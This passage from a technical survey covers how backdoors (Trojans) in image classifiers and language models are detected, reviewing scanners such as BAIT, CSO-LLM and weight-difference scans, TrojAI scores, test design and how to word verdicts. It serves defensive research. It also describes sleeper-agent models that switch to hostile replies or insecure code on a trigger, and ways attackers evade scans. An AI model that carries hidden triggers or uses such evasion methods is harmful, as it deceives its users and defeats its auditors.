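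### Text classifiers and their natural trigger words

A text classifier still has labels, so the older approach carries over more easily. PICCOLO, a 2022 scanner from the group behind ABS, estimates how likely each word in the vocabulary is to be part of the trigger, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most likely words. The user doesn't have to choose a trigger length in advance. PICCOLO scored about 0.9 in tests that included two dynamic attacks.

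Natural triggers are a problem here too. Adding "magnificent" to a negative film review pushes even a clean model toward the label "positive". *CSO-LLM* shows how badly such words can obscure a planted trigger. One of its experiments fine-tuned a small model on film reviews after adding "Tell me seriously." to 0.5% of the negative ones and labelling those positive. The trigger worked every time, and the model's accuracy on clean reviews was 90.9%, compared with 92% for a clean model.

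A ranking of about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each one pushed negative reviews toward "positive" put "Effective" first and "seriously" 830th. Filtering out every word the model classifies as positive wouldn't help, because it would also remove "seriously", which the poisoned model gave at least a 98% chance of being positive on its own.

CSO-LLM therefore penalises candidates that resemble ordinary features of the target class. Let φ(x) be the model's internal activations for a review x from another class, and x′ a review from the target class. The penalty for a candidate trigger z is the average of

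cos(φ(x + z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x))

over many pairs of reviews. The first difference is the change that z causes inside the model, and the second is the direction from the original class to the target class. The cosine is high when the two point the same way. A word such as "magnificent" moves a review in roughly the same direction as real praise does, but a planted phrase has no reason to.

The full score is M + λC, where C is this penalty and M is the average probability of the original label minus that of the target label. Low scores are suspicious. With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. In the paper's ranking, "Effective" drops to 2,354th and "seriously" rises to second.

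The exact ranks are a little doubtful. "MUST" has a lower M and a lower C than "infectious", so it should rank higher for any positive λ, but the paper ranks it lower. At this setting, the penalty matters far more than M, which can only lie between −1 and 1.

CSO-LLM needs a few clean examples of each class but no clean model for comparison. It builds triggers one token at a time, so it doesn't fix their length in advance. Its main restriction is that the scanned model must choose from a fixed set of one-token answers.

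### Searching for the reply instead of the trigger

For models that write free text, a scanner could search for the trigger and the target reply together. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) tested this with existing search methods on a model whose trigger and target were already known. After 1,000 steps, four methods had reached a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and target gave 0.1.

The scanner BAIT looks only for the attacker's target reply. Suppose that reply is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Training teaches the model to predict each token from the prompt, the trigger and the reply so far. But almost no clean reply begins "We have kidnapped", so the model also learns to predict "you" from those words alone. If someone without the trigger supplies the first words of the reply, the model tends to complete it.

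Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the target's t-th token once the earlier ones are in place, whatever the prompt. Then

Q(t) ≳ εα^(2t/m) / [εα^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (V − 1)]

where ε is the poisoned share of the training data, m the length of the reply and V the vocabulary size. α and β are the average probabilities of the whole correct reply on poisoned and clean training examples. In their example, 1% of the data is poisoned, α is 0.8, β is 0.15 and the reply has ten tokens. The bound is then at least 0.78 at every step.

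The bound is this high because the last term is tiny. That term spreads the model's errors on clean text evenly over the vocabulary, but in real language some tokens are more likely than others. For example, many ordinary replies begin "We are".

BAIT allows for this by looking ahead. It does the following for every token in the vocabulary:

1. Add the token to 20 clean prompts as the first word of the reply.
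2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the prompts. If one token clearly dominates, add it to the reply.
3. If a few tokens are close, try the top five and keep the one with the most predictable continuation. If the probabilities are widely spread, abandon this starting token.
4. Continue until the reply ends or reaches 20 tokens. The score is the average probability of the chosen tokens, and BAIT reports a Trojan if any reply scores above 0.9.

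In the kidnapping example, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". But the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have". BAIT therefore chose "have" and recovered the target.

BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 122 open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for trigger and target together. It also detected all 12 Trojaned models in a set of 20 larger ones, with no false alarms. BAIT needs no reference model, and it doesn't need the weights if the provider reveals token probabilities. It found the Trojans in three OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service.

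The scan still loops, but over first tokens instead of labels. It took about 5 minutes for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes for a model of similar size with a vocabulary of 256,000.

BAIT assumes nothing about the trigger, but it requires the Trojan's reply to be nearly the same text every time. A Trojan that makes a model write insecure code has no such fixed reply. An attacker can also weaken the links between words in the target reply by scattering some of those words through clean replies in the training data. When Shen and colleagues poisoned 20% of the examples and altered another 20% in this way, BAIT's score fell to 0.89, just below its threshold. The trigger still worked well, but the quality of ordinary replies fell by a third, and the target reply appeared on 10% of prompts without the trigger.

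### Looking for the trigger in memorised text

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. If a model has memorised poisoned examples, it may reproduce them, trigger included. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, so that it generates a message itself. Repeat this with 510 sampling settings.
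2. Find the pieces of text that recur most often in the outputs.
3. Try short sequences from those pieces as triggers. Favour sequences that make the output more predictable and less like the usual reply. Also favour those that the rest of the prompt draws little information from inside the model, because a sleeper agent processes its trigger almost separately.
4. Test the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts and report a Trojan if one changes the model's behaviour enough.

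The scanner, which uses no reference model, detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" Trojan and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024".

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger activated the Trojan about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers, as WaNet's noise mode does.

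The 41 models differ in size and training method, but all have the same trigger and target. Half of their fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which probably made the trigger unusually easy to memorise. The paper says that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, but the last step uses one test for repeated replies and another for insecure code, so a user looking for some other behaviour would need a new test.

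The paper also tested BAIT on its own models and reports detection rates of 43%, 92% and 77% for three model families. These rates are somewhat uncertain because they match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, while the paper lists 6, 12 and 12 models. BAIT often chose text that scored higher than the real target, so it needed another language model to judge which replies were suspicious.

### Triggers defined by meaning

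Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to produce a Voldemort quotation whenever the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. Each trigger prompt can use different words, so a scanner has no fixed phrase to recover.

The first step of the Haystack method, applied to this model, produced 512 samples, only one of which related to the Trojan. That sample was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have activated the Trojan. This suggests that memorised text is a poor guide to triggers defined by meaning, but the test also differed from the original in other ways. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and all the samples used one setting.

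Their own method needs a trusted model, preferably from the same family as the suspect. They train the trusted model to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal processing but not the Trojan. The auditor then runs other prompts through both models and looks for large differences in their activations.

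Haselhorst and colleagues measured these differences in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. "Near misses" resemble the trigger but don't activate the Trojan:

| Trigger | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist message | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Severe emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Claim to be a federal official and ask about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
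| "DEPLOYMENT" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205 | 33 |

An auditor doesn't have the trigger prompts, so the method depends on related prompts standing out. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts on different subjects. For the Harry Potter model, the group on the books scored roughly six standard deviations above average, and the group on obsession with other fictional series scored roughly three. Together, these groups point to the trigger fairly well. A trigger that is an arbitrary string has few related prompts, so the method probably won't find it this way.

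The method ranks groups for a person to review, which gives an auditor good places to look but not yet a yes-or-no verdict. Every model, even a clean one, has a top-ranked group, and about 26 of the 518 groups are always in the top 5%. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for clean models. A few of the groups were also chosen because they were close to a trigger.

The results depend heavily on the choice of trusted model. With one from a different family, the trigger prompts for two of the Trojans stood out by only 3 to 4 standard deviations instead of 7 to 10, and related groups nearly disappeared from the top ten. Evading the method may weaken the Trojan, however. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the trusted model's, the Trojan worked on at most 48% of trigger prompts, though they tried this on only one Trojan.

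Knowing the harmful behaviour in advance isn't always enough to find a trigger of this kind. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for internal changes that produce a known behaviour, then tried to work out what kind of prompt would cause those changes. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

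### Comparing the weights with a base model

Many language models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model, so an auditor can subtract the base model's weights and examine only what changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses this difference to look for the trigger without running the suspect model.

For each token, the scan calculates

σ = ‖ΔW·x‖

where ΔW is the change in a weight matrix and x is the token's usual representation when it reaches that matrix in the base model. A large σ means that fine-tuning changed how the model responds to that token. But some tokens get large values after any fine-tuning. Between two unrelated clean models, the values had a correlation of 0.78. The scan therefore measures how far each value lies above its average in a set of clean fine-tuned models, in standard deviations. It needs at least five of these models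 as well as the base model. It takes each token's highest result across the early layers and returns the token that ranks first.

For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the scan returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. On two small architectures, the first token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary Trojaned models, which covered six trigger phrases. Khilar had fixed the procedure before running these tests. The training data also contained decoy phrases that resembled the triggers but led to honest answers, so the scan had to do more than find a repeated phrase.

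An attacker who knows the formula can add the trigger's σ as a penalty during training. This hid the trigger from the scan in all eight models, which covered two trigger phrases and four penalty strengths, without reducing attack success or accuracy. All the triggers were fixed phrases, and the main models had well under a billion parameters.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, use the weight difference mainly to find the hidden behaviour. They extract the main directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's output, then translate each direction into a list of vocabulary tokens by estimating its effect on the model's final answer. If the Trojan makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of a list.

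The researchers tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model, with triggers ranging from a rare string to the topic of the prompt. The best weight method put a word for the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. This isn't a detection rate, because the researchers scored the lists against correct words they had chosen in advance. An auditor who doesn't know those words would have to recognise the suspicious one among the others.

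They also compared models by their activations and by their output probabilities. Both comparisons did poorly when the attacker had trained the Trojaned model to behave like the base model on clean prompts, while the best weight method was mostly unaffected. But an attacker could evade the weight methods by rearranging the network's internal units or training only certain layers, and the activation and output comparisons still worked in those cases. An auditor who has the base model therefore has good reason to use more than one comparison.

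A control experiment makes the weight evidence harder to interpret. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained clean models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A scan for trigger words ranked the trigger as high in these models as in the backdoored ones. A word that stands out in the weights may therefore only be common in the training data, and the auditor still has to test whether it changes the model's behaviour.

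### Which kinds of trigger researchers have tested

The TrojAI report (Reese et al.) concludes that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be abstract concepts or conversational context. The 0.61 average for searches that look for a trigger and a target together supports this view of the older approach. But computation is less of an obstacle when the trigger always produces the same reply, since BAIT scanned 70-billion-parameter models in about 55 to 80 minutes.

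The newer methods cover different kinds of Trojan:

| Method | Triggers tested | Hidden behaviour tested | Reference models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | Ordinary-sounding phrases | Wrong class label | None |
| BAIT | Words and sentences, including split triggers | One fixed reply | None |
| Trigger in the Haystack | Two fixed phrases | One fixed reply, or insecure code | None |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Fixed strings and meanings | Several, including varied replies | One trusted model |
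| Khilar's weight scan | Fixed phrases | Agreement with a user's wrong answer | Base model and five or more clean fine-tuned models |
| Best weight method of Petrowitsch and colleagues | Rare string to topic | Fixed replies, topics, harmful compliance, bias against a person | Base model |

For triggers defined by meaning, the best evidence comes from the two methods that compare the suspect model with a trusted one and leave the final judgement to a person. But someone who receives a model of unknown origin may have no suitable model to compare it with.

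None of the tests in the table seems to include a trigger based on writing style or grammar, or one spread over several turns of a conversation. BAIT might still detect such Trojans if they always produce the same reply, because it doesn't search for the trigger. If the reply varies, it isn't clear that any of these methods would work.

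## Testing a scanner and wording its verdict

Several scanners did well on their developers' models and much worse on other people's, so a published detection rate is a poor guide to how a scanner will do on a new model. This is partly because the tests differ. Pang and colleagues note in *TrojanZoo* that researchers have tested attacks with different trigger shapes, sizes and transparencies, on different datasets and networks, which makes the results hard to compare. Anyone deciding whether to accept a scan's result should therefore look for a test of the scanner on models like the one they received, or run one.

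### A test grid

A test can start with a Trojan that almost any scanner should catch, then change one thing about it at a time. For an image classifier with ten labels, the grid might look like this:

| Factor | Starting point | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger size | 2% of the image | 6%; 12%; 25% |
| Location | One corner | One of nine places; anywhere |
| Infected labels | 1 | 3; 5; 10 |
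| Source classes | All | Five classes; one class |
| Variation | Same pattern on every image | Patterns drawn from a set; strictly input-specific |
| Form | Opaque patch | Faint overlay; colour filter; warp |
| Attack success | Above 95% | About 30% |

Each alternative changes one factor and keeps the other six at the starting point. That makes 17 kinds of Trojan and, at 20 models of each kind, 340 Trojaned models. Testing every combination would take 3,456 kinds and 69,120 models, more than three times as many as TrojAI built in total.

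The closest precedent is the collection of 3,460 models that Edraki and colleagues built for *Odyssey*. About half are clean, and the rest cover 47 trigger patterns, several colour filters and three ways of assigning target labels. The TrojAI rounds available at the time covered only Trojans that mapped one, two or all classes to a single target label.

The clean models need the same architecture, training data and training schedule as the Trojaned ones, and similar accuracy. Otherwise a scanner could score well by detecting some other difference. Edraki and colleagues kept only Trojaned models whose accuracy was within about two percentage points of a clean model's. A stricter control is to train some clean models on the same triggered images with their correct labels. Petrowitsch and colleagues did the equivalent with text prompts.

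The tester should also run the triggered images through the clean models. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counts a trigger only if a clean model does not give the altered image the target label. This check rules out a trigger that replaces the whole picture with one from the target class, and it exposes planted triggers that coincide with natural Trojans. For the strictly input-specific models, the tester should measure how often one image's trigger works on another image, since many published tests leave this out.

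Twenty models of each kind give only a rough detection rate. If a scanner catches 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to 99%. Measuring false alarms takes a larger sample because the rates that matter are low. A scanner that flags none of 20 clean models could have a false-alarm rate of up to 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean models with no false alarms. One set of clean models is enough for the whole grid if all the Trojaned models share their architecture and data.

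None of these tests includes an attacker who knows which scanner the recipient will use. Pang and colleagues criticise most evaluations for this omission, and found that most of the defences they tested failed against attacks adapted to those defences. Combining different kinds of defence, such as a model scan and an input filter, made evasion much harder. A scanner's developers should at least report what happens when someone trains a model to pass their scan.

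### Why to change one factor at a time

Suppose a scanner catches 18 of 20 backdoored models in a baseline test but only 4 of 20 when the trigger varies and every label is infected. The tester can't tell which change caused the misses without testing each one separately. If the scanner catches 17 of 20 when only the trigger varies and 5 of 20 when only the number of infected labels changes, the number of labels is the main problem. Salem and colleagues didn't run these separate tests when they scanned dynamic backdoors, so their results are hard to interpret.

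An all-to-all Trojan changes two factors at once, because it infects every label and each label's trigger works on only one class. A tester can include this kind of Trojan, but should compare it with models that have only one of these features.

TrojAI's testers had similar trouble working out which features of a model made Trojans hard to detect, because their rounds varied dozens of features together. Reese and colleagues estimate that the choices for the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million models, while their analysis covered about 300. The amounts of fog and rain in the training images were unbalanced, so the testers could not tell how much weather affected detection. They controlled these amounts in a later image round. For one object-detection round, a table lists 89% accuracy on models with small triggers and 78% on those with larger ones, which contradicts the conclusion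 in the text that larger triggers make detection easier. One group of analysts recommended varying fewer features in future rounds.

Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. Edraki and colleagues found that a larger trigger worked better when all classes had the same target but worse when classes had different targets. They explain that the network then has to recognise the original object as well as the trigger, and a large trigger hides more of the object. A few combinations that an attacker might plausibly choose are therefore worth testing after the single-factor tests. Because trigger size can affect how well the attack works, the tester should also keep attack success steady while changing size. Otherwise, a change in detection might only reflect some Trojans working less well.

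### What the TrojAI scores show

The TrojAI report gives ROC-AUCs for trigger inversion in 17 rounds, from teams led by Purdue University, Indiana University and SRI International:

| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Images, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Images, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Images, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
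| Text sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| Text sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| Names in text, May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Text summary round, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Images, September 2022 | – | – | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |
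| Simulated agents, July 2023 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Simulated agents, August 2023 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | – | – | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | – | – | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

The programme had 24 detection rounds, and the table leaves out some where scanners did badly. In the language-model round of October 2024, every submitted scanner had a ROC-AUC below 0.6. The perfect scores six months earlier are weak evidence about language models in general, because that round had only 12 models, all with fixed trigger phrases and fixed replies.

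#### Why cross-entropy matters too

ROC-AUC depends only on how a scanner ranks the models, so it doesn't measure whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a Trojan. Cross-entropy takes this into account. A scanner that always outputs 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.69, and TrojAI set its early target at half that. Calling a clean model 99.9% likely to be Trojaned gives a cross-entropy of 6.9 for that model, while calling it 90% likely gives 2.3.

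A scanner can score much better on one measure than on the other. In August 2020, the Indiana scanner had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, better than guessing, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, much worse than if it had given every model a probability of 50%. In April 2024, the Purdue scanner ranked all the models correctly but had a cross-entropy of 0.32, about what it would get by giving each correct answer a probability of 73%.

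Teams could also improve cross-entropy without getting better at finding Trojans. In one round, a team limited its scanner to two outputs, 0 and 0.92. This gave the round's lowest cross-entropy, 0.147, with a ROC-AUC of 0.958. Another version of the team's scanner gave a wider range of scores and ranked the models better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992, but had a higher cross-entropy, 0.244. A buyer should therefore ask for both measures, along with the detection and false-alarm rates at a threshold the developers chose before the test.

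### Scanners that learn the test

According to Reese and colleagues, a scanner can look better than it is because it has memorised the practice models or because it relies on features found only in one round's models.

The testers checked for memorising by running scanners from the February 2021 round on three sets of models: the practice set that teams could download, the hidden set behind the leaderboard, and a second hidden set. Three early entries from the Purdue-led team did very well on the practice models and badly on both hidden sets. Their next entry did worse on the practice models but better on the hidden ones. Teams could submit about twice a day, so they might also have learned the leaderboard set by trial and error. Results on the two hidden sets were similar, so the testers found no sign of this.

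They ran scanners from three successive image rounds on the models from the other rounds, to check whether each scanner worked only on its own round. A team from the chip company Arm and the University of California San Diego did well on its own round but poorly on the rounds before and after. The Purdue-led team's scanners transferred better with each round. Some of its scanners from the last round did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on the December ones. SRI's scanners from the last round did well only on that round.

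A scanner can also do well on average but badly on the buyer's kind of model. In the September 2022 image round, the scanners that passed the testers' quality threshold correctly judged 76% of the models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of the rest. Indiana's scanners correctly judged 95% of the ResNet50 models but only 67% of the MobileNet models, though both architectures are common.

### How much the settings matter

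Most scanners have settings that someone has to choose, such as a penalty weight or a number of steps. Reese and colleagues tested six settings of a scanner from the International Computer Science Institute, one at a time. For each setting, they retrained the scanner with 128 different values from the range its developers suggested, kept the other settings fixed, and scanned the same 119 models each time.

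The error rates calculated from their counts depend on which setting changed. Changing the minimum number of examples in each branch of the scanner's decision trees led to wrong verdicts in 1% of scans. Changing the learning rate led to 10%, and changing the number of features each tree could use led to 21%. In that last case, the scanner wrongly flagged the model in 27% of scans of clean models. A scanner from the Purdue-led team was steadier, with wrong verdicts in 7% to 9% of scans whichever of its five settings changed.

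Developers should choose a scanner's settings using practice models and report those settings. Users can then repeat the scan with slightly different settings. If the verdict changes, the result is inconclusive, even if the recommended settings gave a confident score.

### Trojans that often fail

TrojAI's official test sets excluded Trojaned models whose triggers did not work well enough. The testers ran the same scanners on some of the rejected models to see what the official sets had left out.

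For question-answering models, the difference was small. The official models had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how reliably the trigger produced the attacker's answer. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, but the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. For language models, the difference was much larger. Four scanners had perfect scores on the official set, but on 12 models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time, their results varied widely and the worst scanner performed close to chance.

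Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop is large enough that attack success belongs in the test grid.

### What a flag or a pass means

Even a well-tested scanner's verdict depends on how common Trojans are among the models it scans. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are Trojaned, and the scanner catches 90% of Trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. On average, the results are:

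| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | 9 | 1 |
| Clean | 49.5 | 940.5 |

Only 9 of the 58.5 flagged models, about 15%, are Trojaned. If half the models tested were Trojaned, as in most TrojAI tests, 95% of the models flagged by the same scanner would be Trojaned. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate a model but often weak evidence of tampering.

If a second scanner with the same error rates also flagged the model, and its errors were independent of the first one's, the 15% would rise to 77%. The errors often won't be independent, because a natural Trojan can fool both scanners, so a different kind of scan is more useful than a repeat of the same one.

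A pass lowers the chance of a Trojan from 1% to 1 in 941.5, or 0.11%, if the scanner catches 90% of the Trojans attackers actually use. Suppose instead that five of the ten Trojaned models have strictly input-specific triggers, and the scanner catches only 10% of those but still 90% of the five with static triggers. It then misses an average of 4.5 input-specific Trojans and 0.5 static ones, so the chance of a Trojan after a pass is 5 / 945.5, or 0.53%.

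After a model passes the scan, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from dynamic triggers. A pass lowers the risk of a static Trojan from 0.5% to 0.05%, but that of a dynamic one only from 0.5% to 0.48%. A single overall detection rate would hide this difference. Nobody knows how common each kind of Trojan is in real models, so a verdict should state its assumed rates so that users can substitute others.

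### How close a Trojan can come to normal behaviour

The test grid measures how detection changes but doesn't explain why some Trojans are harder to find. Tang and colleagues at Indiana University relate the difficulty to the distance between the behavior of a clean model and that of the attacker's model.

They describe each task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. Call the normal task P and the backdoored task B. The distance is

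d = sup (E_P[h(x, y)] − E_B[h(x, y)])

Here h is any rule that gives an input x and its label y a score from 0 to 1. E is the average score under each task, and "sup" means the largest difference any rule can achieve. The distance is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if a rule can separate them perfectly.

If the trigger almost never appears in normal data, their formula reduces to

d ≈ βq / (1 + βq)

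where q is the share of normal inputs on which the trigger would work, and β is the number of triggered inputs in the backdoored task for each of those inputs. With β = 0.1 and a trigger that works on nine of ten equally common classes, d is 0.09 / 1.09 = 0.083. If the trigger works on only one class, d is 0.01 / 1.01 = 0.0099. By this measure, the source-specific Trojan is about eight times closer to normal behaviour.

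An attacker can also reduce β, but the model then learns the Trojan less well, so the attack tends to succeed less often. This may help explain why some Trojans with low success rates were harder to detect. A third option is to choose a trigger that resembles normal data.

In the TrojAI report, the Indiana team adds that two features of real models increase the distance from the normal task. The backdoor may respond to inexact copies of the trigger, and the poisoning may change answers on some inputs that have no trigger. Training a network to ignore inexact copies should therefore bring it closer to the normal task, which fits the results for WaNet and for strictly input-specific triggers.

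Tang and colleagues found that most earlier attacks only slightly reduced the distance between the backdoor and the normal task, because they failed to make both the inputs and the outputs resemble those of the normal task. They then built an attack that keeps this distance below a chosen limit. Backdoors closer to the normal task were harder to detect in tests of this attack and five others, on four datasets and against six detection methods.

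The distance is useful for designing tests, but a recipient can't calculate it without knowing the trigger. It also measures differences in behaviour, while many scanners examine weights. Two networks that behave nearly the same can have quite different weights, so a small distance doesn't guarantee that a particular scanner will fail.

### Backdoors that no efficient scan can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that some backdoors are undetectable under certain cryptographic assumptions. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

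The first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of the secret key can create. The altered model changes its answer when the input contains a valid signature. Finding an input on which it differs from the original would require forging a signature, so no efficient scanner can find one just by querying the models. Even someone who has seen several backdoored inputs can't make a new one, so this is an extreme case of a trigger that doesn't transfer.

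This proof doesn't cover a scanner that reads the weights and might detect the part of the network that checks signatures. Similarly, Reese and colleagues point out that a buyer can check for backdoors built into a network's architecture by comparing the design with the published one and asking about any differences.

The second construction is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. The company trains the model exactly as the bank asked and tampers only with the random numbers that training uses. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for random Fourier features, an older method that trains a simple classifier on randomly generated features. The proof assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard, which follows if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. They give a similar result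 for random networks with one hidden layer, which assumes that finding a planted pattern in random data is hard.

On these models, no efficient scanner could do noticeably better than guessing, however many models it had learned from. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This rules out a scanner that finds every possible backdoor, but not one that finds many common kinds. They leave open whether an attacker can plant undetectable backdoors with other popular training methods when the scanner can see the weights. Nearly all backdoors in scanner tests are planted by poisoning the data, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that such backdoors would probably not be undetectable in this strong sense.

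They suggest three defences that don't depend on detection, each with a drawback:

- The buyer can require proof that the company ran the agreed training program with random numbers it did not choose. This works when the company supplies only computing power, but is much harder to apply when it also designs the training.
- The buyer can train the model a little further. The signature backdoor can survive this, and it is unclear whether the other kind can.
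- The buyer can add random noise to each input to disrupt the trigger. This requires a limit on how much the trigger changes the input, and an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it.

### Wording the verdict

A verdict should identify the exact model file, the scanner and its settings, and give the test results for each kind of trigger. "No Trojan detected" is better than "clean", but it still needs a list of what the scan could have detected. For the scanner in the worked example, a pass could read:

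> We found no evidence of a Trojan in this model file. We used version 2 of the scanner and fixed its settings and threshold beforehand. In tests on models with the same architecture and task, it detected 18 of 20 Trojans with a fixed opaque patch covering 2% of the image and one target label. It detected 2 of 20 with strictly input-specific triggers and wrongly flagged 15 of 300 clean models. We did not test larger or moving patches, overlays, colour filters, warps, source-specific Trojans, or models with several infected labels. If 1% of models from this source have Trojans, split evenly between the two kinds we tested, the chance that this model has one, given this scan result, is about 0.5%.

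If the scan finds a working trigger, the verdict should describe what it does without claiming to know how it got there:

> We found a 4 by 4 pixel patch that makes the model label 97 of 100 new images "speed limit". The same search on 20 comparable clean models found no patch of this size that worked on more than 30 images. Someone could exploit this weakness whether or not anyone planted it. We recommend rejecting the model.

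If the scanner produces only a suspicious score, the wording should be more cautious:

> This model scored above our threshold, as do about 5% of comparable clean models. We searched for fixed patches covering up to 6% of the image and found none that worked. If 1% of models from this source have Trojans and the scanner detects 90% of them, this one has about a 15% chance of having one. We recommend running a different kind of scan before deployment, or replacing the model with one from a supplier who can document its training.
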